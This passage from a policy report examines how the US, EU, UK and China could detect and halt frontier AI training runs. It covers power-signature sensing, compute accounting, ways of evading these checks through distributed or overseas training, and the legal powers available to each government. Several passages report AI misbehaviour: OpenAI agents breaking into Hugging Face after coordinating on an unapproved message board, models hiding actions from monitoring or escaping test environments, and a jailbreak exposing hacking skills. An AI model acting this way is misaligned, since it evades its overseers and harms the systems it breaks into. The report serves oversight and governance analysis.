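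Real data centres would be messier. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a working one, and they didn't check their model of ordinary use against real power records. Other repetitive jobs, including some ways of answering questions in bulk, can produce a similar beat. Operators may also install equipment that smooths a site's power demand to help the grid, which would blur the signal unless inspectors put the meter between that equipment and the chips. The method works only on training in which the chips keep in step. Sensors closer to the chips do better when nobody is disguising the work. Kimpson and colleagues cite one study in which a probe on a chip's power cable was right 97% of the time, and another in which the chips' own activity counters were right 98% of the time, falling to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguised jobs.

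The main difficulty for a compute limit, though, is that a beat shows that training is going on but not how much compute it uses. If the law allows small runs and adjustments to existing models, the detector will find those too, and officials will still have to work out whether any of them exceeds the limit.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that a data centre's operator keep a register of every job. Inspectors would add up the chip-hours and check the entries by repeating a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. If the registered jobs account for enough of the available chip-hours, too few are left for a forbidden run.

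The share of a site's computing that inspectors must account for depends on the limit. A 1,000-megawatt site would hold about 400,000 Rubin chips. At 16 bits, a run of 10^27 FLOP over 90 days would need a fifth of them, so inspectors could rule it out by accounting for 80% of the chip-hours. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 0.2%, so they would have to account for 99.8%. Records are unlikely to be that complete at a site with thousands of users. Enforcing a low limit at a very large site would therefore require a stricter measure, such as dividing the chips into small groups, with connections between groups that are too slow for training a model but fast enough for answering users' questions. Chips could also have built-in monitors that report or block large training jobs. Researchers have published designs for these, but the hundreds of thousands of chips already in the largest sites would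 need some other check.

### What the four governments may demand

The United States no longer requires developers to report large training runs. President Biden's order of October 2023 required them to tell the government about runs above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and about their security (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making companies report every quarter on runs they planned for the next six months and on any computing cluster with a peak above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. This was close to what the enforcers of a ban would want, because officials would have heard about a run before it began. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. In January 2024 the department had also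 proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models useful for cyberattacks. It had not completed that rule either when Biden left office.

The remaining US rules mostly concern chips that leave the country. The Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips to China and some other countries, and exporters must keep their records for five years. A much broader rule, issued in Biden's last days in office, would have capped chip exports to most of the world but let providers exceed the caps if they accepted strict reporting, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, but warned exporters that they may need a licence if they know a customer will use chips to train AI models, as Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion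 Rule* explains. A later draft rule would have required American approval for AI chip exports worldwide, but the department withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*.

The US government may have better records of a shipment of chips to Malaysia than of a training run in Tennessee. The state laws in California and New York don't fill this gap, because neither requires developers to announce a run in advance. The federal government could probably learn about every run above 10^26 operations on US territory by asking a dozen companies, but no rule written for that purpose would require them to answer.

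The EU does have such a rule. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines expect developers to estimate the total before a large run starts, so a conscientious developer would give notice at about the time training began. The duty applies wherever the model is trained, so a company training in Texas for European customers has to comply. It may not apply to a company that keeps its model to itself, and the Commission has few means of its own to detect a run that a developer doesn't report.

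European energy law gives the EU a partial check. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use, floor area and server capacity to an EU database every year. That threshold is low enough to cover nearly every run in the table. But the reports don't name the customers or describe the jobs, and a yearly report arrives long after a 90-day run has ended. No general EU rule requires cloud companies to identify customers who train models. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a RAND study of how Europe could link its data centres, recommends that the AI Office monitor trends in distributed training, which suggests that the office does not yet do so fully.

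British law does not require companies to report training runs. The government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, and a bill it introduced in November 2025 would extend cyber security law to them. As introduced, the bill covers data centres of 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts or more if a company uses the site only for its own business. Operators would have to give regulators basic details, protect their systems and report serious incidents. This would give regulators a list of sites, including many too small to find by satellite, but the bill is meant to protect those sites from hackers, and operators could comply with it whatever they trained there.

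Of the four governments, China's probably knows the most about its data-centre buildings. Local planning authorities approve data-centre projects. Under rules from 2023, any project expected to use more than 5 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of only about 570 kilowatts, needs an energy review before construction. Two state companies run nearly all of the grid. Companies that sell data-centre services need a licence from the industry ministry, and real-name rules for internet services require cloud customers to prove who they are. The ministry also counts the country's computing capacity, and since 2025 it has been working on standard identifiers for public computing centres so that customers can find spare capacity across the country.

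None of this was designed to find training runs, and developers have no known duty to announce one. The files are also spread over several ministries and many local governments, some of which have reason to exaggerate their own projects. But China's task is smaller. Epoch estimates that Huawei's large new site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Smuggled Nvidia chips are a bigger problem for Washington than for Beijing, because the chips still need electricity from China's state grid.

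| Government | Duty to report a run | Records of data centres | Checks on cloud customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None at federal level since January 2025 | Local permits, utilities, chip export records | Proposed in 2024 for foreign customers |
| EU | Above 10^25 FLOP, for models meant for its market | Yearly energy reports above 500 kW | No general rule |
| Britain | None | Cyber security bill covers sites of 1 MW or more | No general rule |
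| China | None known | Project approval, energy review, state grid, licences | Real-name rules |

### Smaller runs, several sites and foreign data centres

All of these methods will become less effective as training algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At the slowest rate, a model that needs 46 megawatts of Rubin chips today would need less than 10, the level at which satellite detection begins to fail, in about a year and a half, even if chips stopped improving. A model that needs 200 megawatts would get there in a little under three years. A government would then depend on records and informants to find runs that satellites can detect now.

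Large companies already train a single model in several places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method that lets distant data centres work on a model without near-perfect synchronisation. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a company could spread a 10,000-megawatt run over 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Spreading a run this way does little to hide the buildings, since each of the 23 sites would be among the largest in the world today. But officials have to add up the work from all of a company's sites to tell whether a run is over a limit. If some of the sites are in another country, the officials need that country's help.

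Training on many small machines connected over the ordinary internet would be much harder to detect. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) found that the largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the computation of frontier models. Their computation was growing 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for frontier models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch thinks this won't happen this decade, mainly because nobody is likely to assemble enough chips. By a rough extrapolation, a run over 10,000 machines would also need six times as much computation as one in a single data centre.

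That is reassuring for a ban on frontier training, but much less so for a ban with a low compute limit. A year ago, the largest training runs conducted over the internet used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If they had kept growing 20-fold a year, the largest would now use about 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit. Barnett suggests several responses: restrict how much memory an unregistered cluster may have, lower the size at which owners must register, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or give the job to the intelligence agencies. Each would bring the state closer to the private monitoring that Bloomington's mayor objected to.

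For most developers, renting chips abroad is a simpler way to escape notice at home. Chinese companies already use Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres, partly because American export controls have been slow to cover remote use. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to extend the controls to remote use, but the Senate did not take it up. There is no good public estimate of how much training moves abroad this way. A British or French official would not see the building, electricity use or chip imports that usually reveal a large run. They would have to rely on payments to the cloud company, employees at home, or a foreign government willing to look.

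## Which American powers could stop a training run?

Most frontier training runs take place in the United States, so the American government should be best placed to stop one. But CAISI, the American agency that knows most about testing frontier models, can't license a developer, inspect its premises or order it to stop. Asia Society notes that CAISI doesn't control the release of models either. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it.

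Other parts of the government have much stronger powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export law to force two frontier models offline within hours, though both had already finished training.

### The June letter to Anthropic

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not separate American customers from foreign ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its older models stayed online. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

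The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon had found one in Fable 5, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials. They feared that attackers could use it to reach the model's hacking skills. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it saw had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but the letter gave no details to check its account against.

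Lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it to tell one company, in private, that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. BIS usually sends these letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The department doesn't have to publish the letter or hold a hearing first. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that BIS also doesn't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

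Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation against exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreigner.

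It is less clear who made the decision. Lutnick signed the letter, but Transformer says he may have mattered less than others competing to influence the president, including former AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and when a member of Congress asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Transformer reports that CAISI's tests had little effect on the outcome. Both accounts could be true if CAISI supplied an assessment and the people in charge decided on other grounds.

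The department reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed blocked until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Bessent and Wiles had pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

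### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

The administration was gentler with OpenAI that month. It delayed the release of GPT-5.6 and then approved it, according to Transformer, again with little involvement from CAISI. Mayer Brown describes an unnamed developer, probably OpenAI, which announced on 26 June that it had shown its new models to the government. At the government's request, the developer would release them first to a small group of partners whose names the government had. It called this a "short-term step" and expected to release the models more widely within weeks. The government seems to have relied on a request rather than a legal order.

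The letter to Anthropic cut off access to two finished models, and the request to OpenAI delayed the release of another. Neither restricted training, so Anthropic could lawfully have spent all 18 days training a successor to Fable 5. However, its foreign staff could not have used Mythos 5 to help until 26 June, or Fable 5 until 30 June.

### Could export law reach a run?

The rule about foreign staff is the part of export law that comes closest to covering training. When an American company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the export regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The question in June was whether someone who types a prompt and gets an answer has received any technology.

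Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is a considerable stretch. A user never sees the model's parameters or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that BIS concluded in three opinions, published between 2009 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress has also been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access and would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

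The government's best reply is probably that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory could use that access to distill the model. Harvard Law Review answers that the regulations don't treat ordinary software this way. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer doesn't count as a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously work out the source code from it.

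A release probably does take place when engineers work directly with the parameters, according to the Harvard Law Review. Export law therefore applies most clearly to some of the people who train models. A letter about a model still in training could take every foreign engineer off the project overnight, which might badly slow the run at a company that hires internationally. The letter could also prohibit sending a checkpoint to a data centre abroad, which would help officials confirm that a halted run had not moved there.

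But it could not lawfully halt the run. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals under the regulations, so a company that trains a model in Texas with only American citizens and permanent residents exports nothing. The government would have to argue that the training itself was an export, and the June letter contained no such argument.

A company could challenge such a letter in court, but Congress exempted export-control decisions from the statute that courts ordinarily use to review agency actions. The company would mostly have to show that officials had exceeded their powers or breached the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority. The department withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

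### Emergency economic powers

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions and freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury already uses the act to keep some cloud services from Russian customers. Harvard Law Review finds that it would have been a weaker basis for the June order than export law. One reason is the Berman Amendment, which stops presidents from using the act against "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that amendment in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

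The act would fit a domestic training run even less well. The emergency must come at least substantially from abroad, and it would be odd to call an American company's own project in Tennessee a foreign threat. A government lawyer could still argue that the act applies, because foreign investors own shares in several American developers and the Treasury interprets a foreign "interest" broadly. But the Supreme Court has become wary of stretching the act. In February 2026 it ruled that the act does not allow a president to impose tariffs, even though it lets him "regulate" imports.

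A Chinese company that rented American chips for a training run would be a much easier target, because both the customer and the alleged threat would be foreign. A president could probably stop that run under the act.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is more promising because it applies to companies at home. It lets the president demand information from businesses and inspect their premises where necessary to administer the act. President Biden used it to require developers to report large training runs. If Congress keeps renewing the act, most of which would otherwise expire, a later president could restore that requirement without a new law and could probably send inspectors too.

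The act's power to stop a run is much weaker. The president can make companies fill defence orders before others and can allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. In theory, officials could direct a data centre to use its chips for military work instead of the training run, but the developer could continue the run on other chips. Officials would also need a real military use for the chips they took, since a judge is unlikely to count leaving 300,000 chips idle as allocating them.

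Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to get things made. In February the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its models without restrictions on their military use. Using the act to prevent production would invite comparison with President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952. The Supreme Court struck down the seizure because Congress had not authorized it, although the act was already law and Truman could have tried to use its procedures.

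### The supply-chain designation

In February the Pentagon carried out a different threat by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shuts the company out of certain government contracts. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

A company with this designation can still train any model, so the danger to its training is indirect. Announcing the decision, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google are military contractors, and Anthropic trains its models largely on their chips, so an order that broad could have halted its training by cutting off its suppliers. But the laws behind the designation concern what the government and its contractors buy for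 government work. They don't let the Pentagon forbid Amazon to rent chips to a private customer.

Anthropic has challenged two parallel designations, made under different laws, in court and has had opposite results. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

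The September ruling suggests that judges reviewing a stop order may defer to the government's view of a security risk, even when the company is American and the evidence is contested. The August ruling suggests that an order against a single developer is vulnerable to legal challenge if that developer has publicly quarrelled with the administration. A rule covering every training run above a fixed amount of compute would be much harder to challenge as retaliation.

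The cases also took six or seven months to get this far. METR estimates that the length of task the best models can complete roughly quadruples in seven months. That delay would hurt the developer more than the government if the stop order stayed in force during the case, but it would make the order pointless if a judge suspended it.

### What the Constitution would allow Congress to do

All of these laws share a weakness because Congress wrote them for other purposes. Congress could probably write a law for training runs without violating the Constitution, since it can regulate commercial activity that crosses state lines, and building a frontier model is a large activity of that kind.

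Developers would still object under the First Amendment. American courts have treated source code as a form of speech, and a company could argue that a model's parameters deserve similar protection. The government would answer that it was stopping a dangerous activity, regardless of what the model expressed. The TikTok ruling is an encouraging precedent for the government. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld an act of Congress that forced the app's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market, although judges had blocked an emergency order with much the same aim. The precedent is imperfect because the case depended heavily on foreign control.

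The Fifth Amendment would also require due process, which normally means notice and a hearing, though in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards. It requires compensation, too, when the government takes private property. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, so a halt of a few months would probably not require compensation. Developers would have a stronger claim against a permanent ban, but it would be weakened by the fact that they could still use their chips for other work.

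### What the pending bills would add

At least one other proposal before Congress, besides the Sanders–Casar bill, would let officials stop a training run. In July, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of their draft Great American AI Act as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

| Proposal | What officials could stop | Latest known status |
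|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | All training above 10^25 FLOP, until a new regulator is running | Introduced in September |
| FRONTIER Act | Development, release or internal use of a model, for up to 90 days at a time | In committee; sponsor's revised summary of 19 November has no bill text yet |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Operation of a commercial model, after an incident | In committee in late November |
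| AI Security and Innovation Act | Nothing | House science committee amended it in June |
| Great American AI Act draft | Nothing; would require licensed auditors | Sponsors have introduced parts of it separately |

None of these is known to have become law by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. The present Congress ends on 3 January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

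Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company qualifies as a frontier developer once it starts training one, so an order could apply to an unfinished run.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would take effect when the developer received it and expire after 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington,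 according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), an order to halt also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, so a company could not lawfully hand its last checkpoint to a subsidiary and continue training. The order also binds anyone who knows of it and helps the developer break it, and it normally covers any model made by further training the suspended one.

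The section's weak point is its trigger, which requires a risk that is "present or impending" and catastrophic in much the same sense as in the California and New York laws. Officials might be able to show this for a finished model that had escaped its developer's control. They would find it much harder for a half-trained model that had done nothing yet, because no one can tell much about a model before it exists. The section would work in an emergency, but to use it as a standing ban, a government would have to prove such a risk again every 90 days for each model.

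An order under section 8 could also rest on little testing. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but could ignore the advice. The bill requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published methods for making one.

A developer that broke an order could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation. A run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations costs around a million dollars, so a run a thousand times larger would cost about a billion, or $11 million a day over 90 days. A fine of $10 million a day would roughly double that cost. A company that expected to build the most valuable product in history might pay it, but its executives would probably worry more about the bill's criminal penalties for wilful violations.

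The FRONTIER Act would leave most inspection to private auditors. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would each have to employ a government-licensed auditor. The auditor could demand access to records, staff and systems, and would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary about a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could plausibly learn of a dangerous run this way before it ends. But the developer would hire the auditor, and the bill's sponsors evidently see this as a problem, because the bill would require a congressional watchdog to report every year on the auditors' independence.

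Large developers would also have to register before developing a frontier model. They would have to list their owners, offices and contacts, but not their training runs. The fine for failing to register would be only $10,000 a day.

One clause would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would have prevented some uses of the June letter. Officials could perhaps get round the clause by citing foreign spies instead of a catastrophe, as they did in the letter to Anthropic.

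The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Homeland Security Secretary order an operator to cut off users' access to a model or shut it down after an incident, such as the model hiding its actions from monitoring or unintentionally causing ten deaths. The bill has stronger provisions for checking compliance than the FRONTIER Act appears to have. Officials could issue subpoenas, and after an order they would have to verify compliance through an audit, an on-site inspection or a similar review. An operator that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

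But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. A model in training has no customers, so the bill would not cover it. Read literally, the bill would not cover a newly released model either, because the model would have no revenue from the year before, though the Secretary could change the definitions by rule.

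Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began during an internal test with an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the break-in.

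The other two proposals would strengthen CAISI without giving it power over developers. The Great American AI Act draft would move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license the auditors. The AI Security and Innovation Act would order a study of such a move and of whether CAISI needs more authority. Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, State or War departments, partly because the Commerce Department exists to promote business and might not want to restrain it.

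### Fast, but only against access

One argument that the United States could enforce a ban faster than other countries is what happened that Friday in June, when a single letter made two models unavailable worldwide in one evening. The developers, their executives and most of their chips are also within reach of American courts and police.

That speed depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The company called the order a misunderstanding but obeyed it, and switched off far more than the letter required. Compliance was also easy to check, because millions of customers could see that the models were gone. If the order had been to halt a training run and Anthropic had ignored it, nobody outside the company would have noticed immediately.

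Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, sees the June order as a use of enormous power without a coherent framework, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Several members of Congress made similar complaints when Kessler testified. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected to the government making policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler said he expected more rules on releasing frontier models, but added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

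BIS also lacks the expertise to assess models. It has investigators and has asked Congress for $301 million for enforcement, about 20 times CAISI's budget this year, but Kessler told the committee that assessing models was a job for another part of the department. CAISI can assess them, but the June decision could be made without waiting for its advice. That advice would be far more necessary for a decision about an unfinished model than for one about a jailbreak.

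The optimists make the stronger case on cutting off access, but Rozenshtein's criticism is too mild when it comes to training, because no existing American law clearly lets an official halt an American company's training run at home. The government would have to rely on its influence over companies that want its contracts, export licences and goodwill. OpenAI's willingness to hold back GPT-5.6 suggests that a request often works. A request is least likely to work on a developer that believes it is a few weeks from superintelligence, and that developer could keep training while the government looked for legal authority to stop it.

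## Can the British government inspect a developer or order a halt?

The British government also relies on requests, and it has far less power than the US government to back them up. Parliament has never passed a law that specifically lets officials demand a frontier model, inspect its developer or stop its training. A cyber security bill that could become law within weeks would let officials inspect some developers and test their models, but it concerns AI used by essential services that depend on it, such as power companies and hospitals.

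### Ten gaps in British law

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps. On 13 October the committee had questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally AISI and senior officials, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The table shows how these gaps relate to the tasks of enforcing a ban.

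| Gap | Task it affects |
|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | Defining what is banned |
| No statutory power to get access to models | Examining a model |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Examining a model |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use before release | Examining a run and stopping it |
| No proof of safety before release | Examining a model |
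| No mandatory incident reporting | Finding dangerous projects |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Stopping a release |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Stopping a release |
| Inadequate liability and redress | None directly |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Finding dangerous projects |

The committee points out that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee it access to a model before release, news of an incident, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". If AISI concluded that a model was dangerous and the developer disagreed, the developer could release it anyway.

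The gap on training and internal use matters most for a ban, because it concerns the period before a model has any customers. MPs had a recent example of what can go wrong in that period. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, after communicating through a message board that nobody had approved. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what companies must report after such an incident and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

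The gap the committee identified in the power to halt AI concerns deployment. With only that power, a minister could take a chatbot off the British market, but its developer could go on training the next one. A power to halt a training run would have to come under the controls on training, but those controls could be much milder, such as a duty to keep a model in a secure environment.

Even if the government filled all ten gaps, it would have trouble finding a training run. None of the gaps concerns chips, electricity or data centres, so officials would depend on what developers and whistleblowers told them.

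The committee recommends five approaches together: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. It does not recommend a ban on development. The committee says the government must make decisions about acceptable risk because it answers to Parliament, but it also wants to protect the voluntary cooperation that AISI depends on. This seems to favour giving new powers to ministers or a separate regulator rather than to AISI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found in September that many of Britain's existing regulators deal with some harms from AI, but that no single body coordinates their work and the law does not target the people who create AI systems.

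The government has two months, until mid-January, to reply to the business committee's report, and is not known to have replied yet. In September, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote to the committee's chair that he was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he made no commitments on the government's behalf (Narayan, 2026). Andy Burnham was still only making a request when he appealed to AI companies on 30 November, 12 days after the report.

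### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government's November 2025 bill on data-centre security would also update the rules for essential services and cover companies that manage other firms' computer systems. A regulated company would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours of learning of it and send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre would receive both reports. The duty would also cover serious breaches that had not yet disrupted any service. Officials might therefore hear quickly about an AI agent that broke into a British data centre, but not about a training run that involved no serious incident.

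Under the bill as introduced, companies could be fined up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, for the more serious breaches. The bill would also let ministers direct a regulated company to deal with a threat to its systems that endangers national security. A company that defied a direction could be fined up to £17 million or 10% of turnover.

These directions might be the closest the bill comes to a power to halt a training run in Britain. If AISI had evidence that a model being trained in a large data centre near London was likely to break out of its test environment, a minister could argue that the model threatened the data centre's own systems and direct the operator to disconnect the machines. But the drafters plainly had hackers in mind, and the argument would not work against a run that was merely very large, because it depends on evidence about a particular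 model.

Some MPs wanted a clearer power and in June proposed a new clause, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), to give ministers last-resort powers in an AI emergency. This was the "kill switch" that Alex Sobel and ControlAI had worked on. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) shows that the bill completed its Commons stages on 16 June and went to the House of Lords the next day. The bill evidently went without the clause, because peers were still calling for a kill switch in September, as Kelly reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026).

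In August the government proposed narrower measures, including a possible ban on buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*). Ministers could use a power like this to bar an AI company from supplying critical sectors. They would not need the company's cooperation, because they would be ordering British hospitals and power companies not to buy from it. The company would lose those customers but could still sell to everyone else, and the power would not restrict its training.

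Britain has done this before with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone equipment. In 2020 the government told mobile operators to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, and a 2021 act gave such instructions a legal basis. The policy removes the equipment from British networks, but Huawei continued to make it for other countries.

### The October clause on AI developers

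On 12 October the government said it was considering changes to the bill to deal with AI more directly. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament, named near misses that companies ought to report, risks from AI that spread across organisations, and incidents that officials ought to understand properly. It gave loss of control as one of the reasons. The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as finding out how AI cyber security incidents occur and preventing more of them.

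According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the government is seeking very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require developers to run tests themselves. Ministers could impose sanctions on companies that refused.

A developer would come under the clause through its customers. If an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, Smith explains, the model and its developer could both count as critical suppliers. The same could happen if the energy company used a product that somebody else had built on an open-weight model, so a developer in Beijing could fall under British law without knowing that the company used its model.

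In principle, this would give officials much of the access they lack. If British power companies use Anthropic's Claude models, for example, officials could presumably demand to test them whether or not the White House approved, and Anthropic would break British law by refusing. If ministers could fine developers on the same scale as companies that defy a direction, a developer with a turnover of £30 billion would risk a fine of up to £3 billion, several times the fine for a single 90-day violation under the American FRONTIER Act.

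The clause probably does not cover training, except incidentally. A model in training has no customers, so it cannot be critical to anybody's electricity supply. Its developer might be a critical supplier because of an earlier model, and an inspector examining that model could well learn something about the next one. Ministers might also argue that they needed to test the next model because the same power companies would soon be using it. But a power to inspect does not allow them to halt training, and judges would expect any demand to relate to the security of essential services. The clause would not apply at all to a developer that kept its best model for its own engineers and sold nothing to British companies.

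A month after the government tabled the clause, the committee still listed access, training and halting among the gaps in its report. This is only weak evidence about the clause, because the bill was not yet law and the committee may have been describing existing law.

Smith objects that the government introduced such wide powers at the last stage where peers could make substantial changes, leaving one day, 26 October, for real scrutiny. Parliament has had a little more time than that, as the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and the Lords are due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December (Business Quarter). The bill was therefore not yet law on 5 December, but royal assent normally follows within days once both houses agree on a text.

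Even then, officials could not use the AI powers immediately. The government plans to consult industry and set out the details in secondary legislation, which ministers write under powers in the act. That usually takes months, and it will decide matters important for a ban, such as which developers count as critical and what an inspector may ask to see. The bill would also limit information sharing with foreign governments to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence partners, which include the United States. British inspectors could apparently share alarming findings with the United States, which is better placed to act on them, but not with China.

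### What existing laws could stop

To halt a training run before the bill took effect, ministers would have to find a law that Parliament passed for another purpose.

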